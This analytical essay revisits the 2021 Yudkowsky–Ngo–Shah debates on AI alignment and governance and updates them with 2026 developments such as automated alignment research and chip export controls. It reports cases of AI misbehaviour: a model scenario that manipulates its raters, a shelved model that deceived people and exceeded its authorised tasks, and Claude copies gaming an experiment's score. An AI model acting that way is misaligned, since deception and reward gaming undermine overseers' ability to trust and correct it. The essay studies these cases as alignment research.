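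AI has since done some of the work Shah described. In February 2022, DeepMind researchers reported using one language model to write questions that drew tens of thousands of offensive replies from another. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Most of the explanations were poor, but about a thousand scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for how well they predicted the neuron's behaviour. Shah was right that an AI far from able to take over the world could do these jobs. Yudkowsky had not denied this, and nobody has yet turned explanations of individual neurons into a readable program for a whole language model.

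### Why would the AI have the wrong goal?

Shah and Yudkowsky spent most of the rest of the log discussing whether an AI trained to behave well would still behave well when it became powerful. The question applies both to an AI that does alignment research, because somebody has to train it, and to the methods it finds, because they will have been tested only on systems that people can control.

At Shah's request, Yudkowsky described how a disaster might happen. In his scenario, DeepMind trains a successor to MuZero on every video game, huge amounts of text and simple tasks with robots. The system learns that some of its problems depend on the people who produce the text, and begins to manipulate them, much as an AI playing Super Mario Bros learns to deal with enemies. DeepMind recognises the warning sign and can train away the visible manipulation, but it doesn't know how to remove the cause.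 Meanwhile, AGI is getting easier for everyone else to build. Shah said he would expect trouble too if he shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about how hard alignment was and there was no agreement against racing.

He then proposed a simple remedy to examine its flaws. Developers could show an AI a wide range of ordinary situations, such as emails that need a reply, and have people rate what it does. Yudkowsky called these "weak-safe" domains, where the AI isn't clever enough to do damage or fool the people rating it. A pivotal act would be very different from anything in those domains. He expected the AI to remain capable in the new situation but not to remain corrigible.

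Shah thought such an AI was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Using Yudkowsky's own example, he argued that a robot trained to drive only blue cars wouldn't necessarily drive red ones badly, so Yudkowsky shouldn't be sure that good behaviour would fail to carry over. Yudkowsky replied that ability and corrigibility are different kinds of thing, because resisting interference is part of being good at reaching a goal. Soares added that every task an AI trains on rewards good general problem-solving, but the tasks don't contain the particular values people want it to have. Shah thought the text that language models learn to predict does contain a lot of human values.

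Shah and Yudkowsky made some progress in discussing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI knows that it should serve a person's goals but has to infer them from what the person does. Shah liked it because such an AI would ask questions and avoid rash, irreversible actions while it was unsure. Yudkowsky objected that it would stop listening once it thought it knew the answer, and that nobody knew how to make sure the answer was right. Shah accepted that this was not corrigibility in Yudkowsky's sense, a property that protects people when they have built the AI wrongly. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI could be uncertain about its goal and learn it from evidence without being incoherent. He had proposed something similar in 2001 but still knew no reliable way to make it work.

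Shah was most puzzled by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were. He usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem they raised, but not that people were nearly certain to die if it went unsolved. Yudkowsky replied by comparing alignment to rocketry. The strains in a rocket are so large compared with the strength of its materials that almost any mistake makes an explosion more likely, and engineers are hardly ever surprised by a rocket that comes back with fewer scratches than they expected. He thought alignment researchers were still at the optimistic stage before the first explosion. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as their ideas failed, but withdrew the offer when it became clear that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was everyone dying.

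The rocket comparison is a good reason to expect unpleasant surprises, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of the outcome, because engineers learned to build reliable rockets by blowing up small ones and finding out why. Shah identified this as a possible crux. He agreed that people die if they fail to align a superintelligence they can't control, but he mostly didn't agree that experience with weaker systems would tell them almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in the 1950s hoped to make rapid progress on AI over a summer. They learned that it was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI. If that is typical, an AI doing thousands of alignment experiments on small models might mostly discover that the problem is hard.

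On 13 November Shah suggested using AI to help people supervise AI. In a scheme called debate, two copies of a model give different answers to a question and argue, and a human judge rewards the one with the better case. Training would begin with mathematics and matters of fact, move on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and end with what to do next in a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do when each AI called the other's plan murderous. Shah answered that, if the training had generalised perfectly, the right plan should have a chain of arguments behind it that people could follow. Yudkowsky did not believe in the scheme at all. He expected something more like MuZero to end the world while text-only models were still failing to design anything interesting.

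Shah has done better on this last point so far. He thought that a system trained on text and human judgement would eventually learn to do real science, though probably not efficiently enough to compete. He also expected researchers to find a way to let models think for longer about harder questions. They did so in 2024, and the models that now do research work this way. Yudkowsky had accepted that small design changes might make a "GPT-5" much more capable, and said that it would then be dangerous in the same way as his MuZero successor.

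Shah ended the exchange on 14 November by saying that when he asked why an AI would have a misaligned goal, he often got a circular answer that described how a capable AI with a misaligned goal would behave. He listed four better arguments, such as that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good ones, and asked whether Yudkowsky relied on those. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he came back to it on 21 February 2022 because he was unhappy about letting the series stop with a major question unanswered.

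In the log of his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky gave two groups of reasons. The first is that training for a goal produces a system whose own goals happened to fit that goal in the training environment. His example was again evolution, which produced people who built Moon rockets without caring much about having descendants. The second is that people can't show an AI what they really want, only their ratings, which contain the usual human errors. An AI that learned perfectly how the ratings come about would have learned that it could get higher ones by deceiving the raters or taking control of the rating system.

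Together these mean that the AI goes wrong if it learns the wrong goal and also if it learns exactly the goal that the ratings represent. They explain why Yudkowsky expected misalignment by default, but not why the errors must be large enough to kill everyone, which Shah doubted. An AI that learned the ordinary meaning of honesty from its training text might end up closer to what people wanted than their ratings were. Shah raised a similar possibility on 13 November, when he asked whether it would be so shocking if training simply connected the AI to concepts it already understood.

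### AI as a researcher in 2026

Yudkowsky recommended starting with nanosystem design as the less dangerous subject, but AI companies have gone ahead with the kind of work he ranked as more dangerous. Claude writes over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, and people regularly talk to chatbots about their feelings. No AI-designed nanosystem or AI doing alignment research has killed anyone, but this doesn't refute his ranking, which was about systems strong enough to solve alignment.

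Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much research their AI now does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is a rough guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looked at tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks of this length that researchers gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

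There is also some evidence about judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, so this is stronger evidence than the amount of code Claude writes.

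None of these figures is specifically about alignment, and faster AI research in general may not help with it. Suppose alignment needs eight more years of work at the present rate, and a lethal AI needs four. If an AI assistant doubles the speed of both, alignment still needs four years and the lethal AI arrives in two. People are no better off unless AI speeds up alignment research a good deal more than it speeds up everything else, or they deliberately assign it more alignment work.

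OpenAI's experience in September 2026 suggests that AI can speed up a company's research without a matching improvement in alignment. At the start of the month, OpenAI published an account of how AI was accelerating its work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that the acceleration was creating new dangers. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Three weeks later, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised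 to do.

This looks a little like the warning sign in Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind. It went better than in his story, because the tests found a fault and the company held the model back. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Yudkowsky would ask whether its developers had removed the cause of the deception or only the signs of it, and a better score on the same tests could not show which.

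The most direct test of Ngo's proposal so far is *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. It studied a small version of the problem of supervising an AI smarter than oneself. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisor, and measure how much of the gap between the two the strong model recovers. A score of 0 per cent means it does no better than its teacher, and 100 per cent means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share results, then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 per cent. The cost was about $18,000.

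This is a real and large result in alignment research. It also weakens Yudkowsky's question about why people don't do the work themselves, since few laboratories could hire 800 hours of skilled research at that price and have it finished within a week. But the copies of Claude were trying to raise a score, and some found ways to do so without solving the intended problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher. When Anthropic tried the best method on a full-sized Claude model, with the training system it uses for its products, it found no statistically significant improvement.

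So AI can already beat people at an alignment problem when a computer can score the attempts. Much of what worried Yudkowsky can't be scored this way, because an AI with good goals and one pretending to have them may do equally well on every test. The disappointing result on the larger model also bears on Shah's question about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. In this case they didn't, even though both models already existed and people could control them. But this was only one method, and the next round of automated research could look for methods that do better on large models.

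## Could governments stop dangerous AI without such an act?

Governments might be able to give alignment researchers more time by keeping everyone away from the most dangerous systems. Ngo had suggested two ways of doing this in his notes on the first session, and he brought them up again on 8 September 2021. One was to monitor every project that might produce AGI closely enough that the United States and China could build it together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. The other was to provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would scare the most important decision-makers into holding back progress.

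Ngo and Yudkowsky spent only a few messages on these ideas. Ngo correctly predicted that Yudkowsky would not find them pivotal enough. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring strict enough to work was not politically feasible, given how countries behave "in history books instead of fantasy", and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the idea barely involved AI, so if it was possible, people could already do it. He asked readers not to try, saying it would backfire badly. His point that people could already do it is weaker than he suggested, because what countries will accept depends on how frightened they are. A treaty that was hopeless in 2021 might not be hopeless after a serious accident.

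Yudkowsky replied to the second idea that "sufficiently compelling arguments" meant superhuman manipulation, which he said was about the worst subject on which to try to align an AI. This is a good objection to having an AI write irresistible speeches, but Ngo had also mentioned demonstrations and proofs, which a leader's own experts can check. For example, a laboratory that catches its model sabotaging a test isn't manipulating anyone if it lets outsiders repeat the experiment.

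### "They don't"

On 14 September, Ngo asked how Yudkowsky expected governments to respond to AI. They began with the best precedent Yudkowsky could think of, the effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, which included installing a direct line between their leaders. Yudkowsky treated this effort as the upper limit of what rival powers can manage, and doubted that today's governments could set up such a line if they didn't already have one.

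His simplest forecast of how governments would react was "They don't." He expected them to prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any borrowers defaulted. He gave this a probability of more than 50 per cent for a single government, such as the American or British one. He added that two cabinet officials from somewhere might have a high-level discussion.

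If governments did react, Yudkowsky expected them to do exactly the wrong thing in some specific way that nobody could foresee. His example was from COVID, when the US Food and Drug Administration banned hospitals from using their own tests while the official tests were giving bad results. Ngo suggested another possible lesson, that governments will restrict a new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said that if it were true, the world would have agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

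Ngo said he was not predicting this, only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast such severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky said he hadn't forecast them or even realised they were an option.

Both lessons fit what happened, but they apply to different kinds of policy. Governments were bad at jobs that needed skill, such as running a testing programme, but surprisingly willing to take crude, expensive measures, such as closing every restaurant. Shutting down large data centres would be more like closing restaurants. The bigger problem with Ngo's lesson is that governments ordered the lockdowns once people were dying, whereas a ban on lethal AI has to come before anyone dies.

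Ngo also asked how much safer people would be if only two governments were developing AGI, or if the United States were ten years ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky said "vastly safer" to both, but still put the chance of survival below 50 per cent. In his view, then, even completely stopping the spread of AGI would probably not save humanity, because the few remaining builders would still have to align it.

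### How much effort would it take?

In his written case of 25 September, Ngo tried to compare political measures on a single scale. For each one, he asked how seriously leaders would have to take the risk before they adopted it, and how powerful and competent they would have to be for it to make a difference. He combined the answers into an "amount of competent power applied" and listed some benchmarks, roughly in ascending order and with a focus on American effort:

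1. banning chemical and biological weapons
2. the response to COVID
3. nuclear non-proliferation
4. the International Space Station (about $75 billion)
5. climate change (more than $154 billion, "but not very effectively")
6. Project Apollo ($156 billion in 2019 dollars, and 400,000 people at its peak)
7. the First World War
8. the Second World War

The order doesn't simply follow cost. The US government spent more than $4 trillion on COVID relief, over twenty-five times the price of Apollo, yet COVID comes second from the bottom. Ngo may have thought much of the money was not spent competently, or he may have been working quickly, since he said he had only just come up with the framework. Yudkowsky commented only on the top of the list. He wrote that an effort like the Second World War "starts to buy significant amounts of time", but that governments would come nowhere near it before the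 world ended.

Ngo then placed three proposals on the scale, and Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about them in the margins, with Shulman joining in.

| Proposal | Ngo's estimate | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons | Yudkowsky: closer to the First World War. Shulman: much harder than a chemical weapons ban, but perhaps much easier than Yudkowsky thought |
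| The US and China enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy | Climate change | No new estimate, though most of the objections to the first proposal apply |
| The US and China start a joint AGI project in good faith | Project Apollo | Yudkowsky: strange to rank this as harder than the other two |

Yudkowsky called the first estimate "wholly false". He argued that chemical weapons were easy to ban because people hated them and nobody was making a fortune from equipment that could also produce them, whereas AI is easier to build and far more profitable. To keep everyone else out, the United States and China would have to close GPU factories and clusters in countries that had been their military allies, perhaps while continuing their own AI work. He thought this would take credible threats of military action against those countries, and compared it to banning advanced metal-forging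 so that no other country could get ahead in making aeroplanes.

Shulman agreed that chemical weapons were a poor comparison. Countries gave them up because they were not much use in war, and some had used them since. He wrote that the ban on biological weapons had "failed completely", because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest bioweapons programme in history, and the United States could not be sure that the programme existed. But he thought Yudkowsky's metal-forging comparison was wrong too, because forging is cheap and goes on all over the world, whereas the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain. If AGI required a lot of computing power by the standards of 2021, a few countries could control it through that supply chain. Shulman also suggested that sharing the benefits with allies, and letting them post observers to check on the Americans, would make threats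 less necessary.

On the joint project, Yudkowsky objected to the order. Coordination gets harder with every country that has to agree, and harder still if its people don't want to. Two governments can start a joint project by themselves, but to keep AI from the rest of the world they would have to impose conditions on other countries. Ngo cited an article about the space race as evidence that such a project might be possible. According to the article, Kennedy and later Johnson offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission, and Khrushchev came close to accepting. Ngo wasn't sure how reliable the source was. Nearly accepting an offer is also far from building a rocket together, but it suggests that rivals are sometimes more willing to share a prestigious project than they seem.

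In support of the second proposal, a reader of Ngo's case argued that countries could ban AGI without worrying about missing out if narrow AI turned out to be good enough for nearly everything people would trust an AI to do. This argument was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now, because a ban today might take away general models that companies already sell.

### One maker of lithography machines

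Shulman's point about the supply chain partly changed Yudkowsky's mind. Chipmakers print the finest circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this. On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that governments might therefore be able to lock down the supply of AI chips with an effort on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second.

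He worried that the lock would not last. Other countries could start to copy the supply chain, even if their chips were one or two generations behind. To prevent this, somebody would have to be ready to fire cruise missiles at any new ASML, which would again require an effort on the level of the Second World War.

Shulman replied that China had been trying for some time. It had spent tens of billions of dollars and won some of the market for older kinds of chip, but had failed at the most advanced ones. He thought a trillion dollars would make success much more likely, but that money was not the main obstacle. Much of the knowledge is in people's heads and in networks of suppliers, and officials had already lost some of the subsidies to swindlers. Yudkowsky then asked whether, if aliens carried off some of ASML's staff, the Earth would be stuck for years because nobody else could teach the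 trade.

Shulman answered a version of the question in which the aliens also took ASML's many suppliers. One EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, many of them unique. He thought the world would fail to rebuild the capacity in two years but succeed in ten. Yudkowsky said this sounded reasonable, as far as he knew.

That is a long time by the standards of his own argument, in which the first holders of AGI have three months to two years before it spreads. A five-year lock would last more than twice as long as the longest window he allowed. But seizing or closing ASML would not affect chips already running in data centres, so governments would also have to find and supervise those.

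### The nuclear comparison

Governments have kept nuclear weapons fairly scarce, and in the live conversation on 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what this implied for AI. Ngo imagined a 1930s Yudkowsky who looked at the trends and concluded that people would be building atomic bombs in their back yards thirty years after the first one, because no government was competent enough to stop them. Ngo didn't think he could have given a convincing reply at the time. This imagined Yudkowsky would have called an accurate description of the next eighty years "insanely optimistic".

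Yudkowsky himself said "Mmmmmmaybe". He agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but thought there were special reasons for it. Not every country can mine uranium, and enrichment centrifuges remained hard to build outside the most developed countries. The great powers did not want anyone else to have the bomb, and nobody stood to gain from starting a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons also did not "produce streams of gold" and then ignite the atmosphere when their owner turned the stream up past an unpredictable point.

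Ngo remarked that nuclear power is a kind of stream of gold. Yudkowsky later answered that power stations were like narrow AI in this comparison. Building more produces more wealth, and some designs help spread weapons, but no station has an unmarked dial that makes its owner richer and richer until it destroys the world. He said he would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI produced no more wealth, better software could not reduce the hardware AGI needed, and the button that destroyed the world had a clear label.

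Ngo admitted that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful. But he expected people to discover more ways to control AGI as they learned how it worked, just as arms control became easier to plan once people understood uranium enrichment. He gave the example of computing power, which had hardly seemed worth restricting when progress appeared to depend on algorithms. Yudkowsky objected that complexity does not generally make things easier for governments to control. He accepted the example of computing power, which depends on a fact about the chip industry.

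Shulman said the biological weapons treaty had done much worse than the nuclear and chemical ones because the great powers cared little about these weapons and so signed a treaty with no means of checking compliance. The treaty also allowed "defensive" research that was about as dangerous as the offensive kind. The nuclear and chemical agreements had inspections, which worked. Shulman said the equivalent for AI would be for countries to sign a pleasant, unenforced statement of safety principles and then all build AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

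### What better algorithms do to a ban

Yudkowsky's second condition, about software, is the one that people can measure. Ngo cited an OpenAI study of how much computing power it took to train a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012. Seven years later it took 44 times less, which is an improvement of about 1.7 times per year (44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7).

Yudkowsky accepted that if governments controlled all the training chips and there were no more public GPU farms, the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for seven years while its hardware requirements fell 44-fold. This was a limited concession, because he was assuming an AGI like a nuclear weapon, with clearly labelled buttons and no temptation to turn it up. But he was agreeing that software progress at that speed would not by itself defeat a ban.

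More recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many AI benchmarks on one scale of ability and estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 44-fold improvement takes a little over two years instead of seven. Shah, who had argued with Yudkowsky in November 2021, was a co-author of the paper.

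The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that progress has sped up by that much. OpenAI's researchers studied one fairly easy task in image recognition, while Ho and colleagues studied general ability across many tests. Estimates vary a lot even for image recognition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one where the computing power needed for a fixed result halves every 9 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is 2.5-fold a year, and the range of 1.4-fold to 8-fold includes both OpenAI's figure and the sixfold one.

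The difference matters a lot to a ban that works by limiting hardware. Suppose that training a lethal system takes a million chips, and that governments let nobody have more than a thousand. Someone could build the system within the limit once better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 1,000. At 1.7-fold a year this takes about thirteen years, but at sixfold it takes less than four. Governments could lower the limit to keep the same margin, but at the faster rate it would fall to a single chip within four years. A reader of the October log likewise argued that better algorithms could change the job from controlling factories and supply chains to controlling every GPU in the world.

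However, somebody working secretly on a thousand chips probably wouldn't get the full sixfold improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain comes from methods that help mainly at large scale, so companies with a lot of computing power have benefited more than small ones. A strict limit would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A ban might therefore last much longer than the sixfold figure suggests, though nobody knows how much.

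Yudkowsky was more worried about a sudden change of method, like the arrival of deep learning, which he dated to 2006. He thought that after another such change, governments would have to lock up individual GPUs. Ngo did not expect this, and was not sure that deep learning had been such a break, since neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly steadily over several decades. Yudkowsky answered that he had lived through it, and that neural networks had not been prominent among the solutions when Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of what its users would think of films.

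### Ngo's conclusion and Soares's two cruxes

Ngo ended his written case less hopeful about governments. He wrote that the effort his proposals required was "too high to justify the level of optimism about AI governance" he had started the debate with. But he had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism "less convincing than I expected". On balance he now rated the risk from AI higher than before the debate, though he expected his views to stay unsettled while he looked into particular policies.

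His pessimism came from comparing the effort he expected with the effort he thought was needed. He thought it likely that governments and the wider public would put as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID, and plausible, but not likely, that they would match the effort on climate change. By his estimates, a COVID-level effort would be enough to keep other countries from leading in AI, but not enough for a ban on autonomous AI or a joint project. If Yudkowsky was right that keeping other countries from leading would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, a COVID-level effort would not be enough for any of the three.

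He still had one reason to expect more from governments than they had shown so far, which was that problems become easier to understand, publicise and solve as they get closer. He thought this was a large part of why so many past predictions of doom had not come true. He expected people to find increasingly convincing examples of misaligned AI, and recommended preparing to publicise them.

After the session on 4 October, Soares named two big remaining cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept. This included whether it quickly turns harmless AI systems into frightening ones, and whether the systems people build will acquire it before systems without it have ended the acute risk period. The second was how easy it would be to end that period, for example with politics or harmless AI alone. He suspected that progress on the second had to wait until Ngo had thought about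 governance strategies.

Ngo agreed that his next step was to find concrete plans that excited him, and he expected this to take a long time. He said this was in some sense his full-time job, but he felt far behind people who had worked on governance for longer. He does not seem to have ended up favoring the usual policies. In *ricraz's Shortform* (ricraz is his forum name), he later explained that his political views were unusual and that he was uninterested in almost all of the AI governance work that others in the community were funding. Yudkowsky had moved slightly toward governance because of the chip supply chain, and MIRI later campaigned for an international halt.

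### Governments in 2026

The United States now restricts AI hardware, though for a different purpose. It began to limit sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines as well. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, another gap that the Commerce Department closed on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify who is using the chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires new licences for selling advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies based in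 hostile countries to train advanced models.

These controls count against Yudkowsky's claim about military threats, since the United States got its allies to give up valuable sales without threatening force. But it asked them only to stop supplying a rival, not to close their own data centres, and American companies can still build whatever they like.

Enforcement has also been uneven. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is suspected of sending Nvidia's chips on to China. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have put off restricting sales to the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, whose leader Trump was about to meet. In Ngo's terms, American leaders take the matter seriously, but they give a trade truce priority.

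China's progress in lithography so far fits Shulman's estimate fairly well. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gives its power as 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use several hundred. The light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that experts doubt China will have a usable machine within the next decade. Shulman's ten-year estimate assumed the whole world was working on the problem, so one country could well take longer.

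Later events have also supported Yudkowsky's worry about older chips. China started producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, and planned to deliver them to its major chipmakers in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Chinese companies had already used imported machines of this kind to make fairly advanced chips at a higher cost, so an embargo on EUV machines has slowed China's chipmaking but not stopped it.

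The measures that deal directly with AI safety are weaker. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (the law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that the administration now uses this term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside auditors are an improvement on the treaty Shulman described, which had no means of checking. But the commitments would not stop a company from scaling up its AI, and a company can withdraw from them.

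In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement there would bring in the countries that matter most. But bodies like the G20 tend to produce statements of principle, and Shulman's bioweapons example shows that these achieve little without inspections.

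Yudkowsky's forecast that governments would not react was too pessimistic. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI. He was closer to the truth in expecting governments to do little to prevent the disaster he had in mind. No major government has limited how capable an AI may be, or agreed with its rivals on what to do if a company gets close to building a lethal one.

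Ngo's forecast of a COVID-level effort has not come true so far. During the pandemic, governments closed schools and borders within weeks and paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. They have spent far less on AI risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, began with £100 million. The chip controls are a bigger effort, but they are mainly meant to keep America ahead of China, so only part of that effort can count as reducing the risk Ngo meant.

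He set no deadline, though, and governments did hardly anything about COVID either until people were falling ill. His forecast could still come true quickly after an AI disaster that killed some people but left everyone else able to respond. Yudkowsky doubted that such a disaster would happen, because he expected the first AI capable of killing on a large scale to kill everybody.
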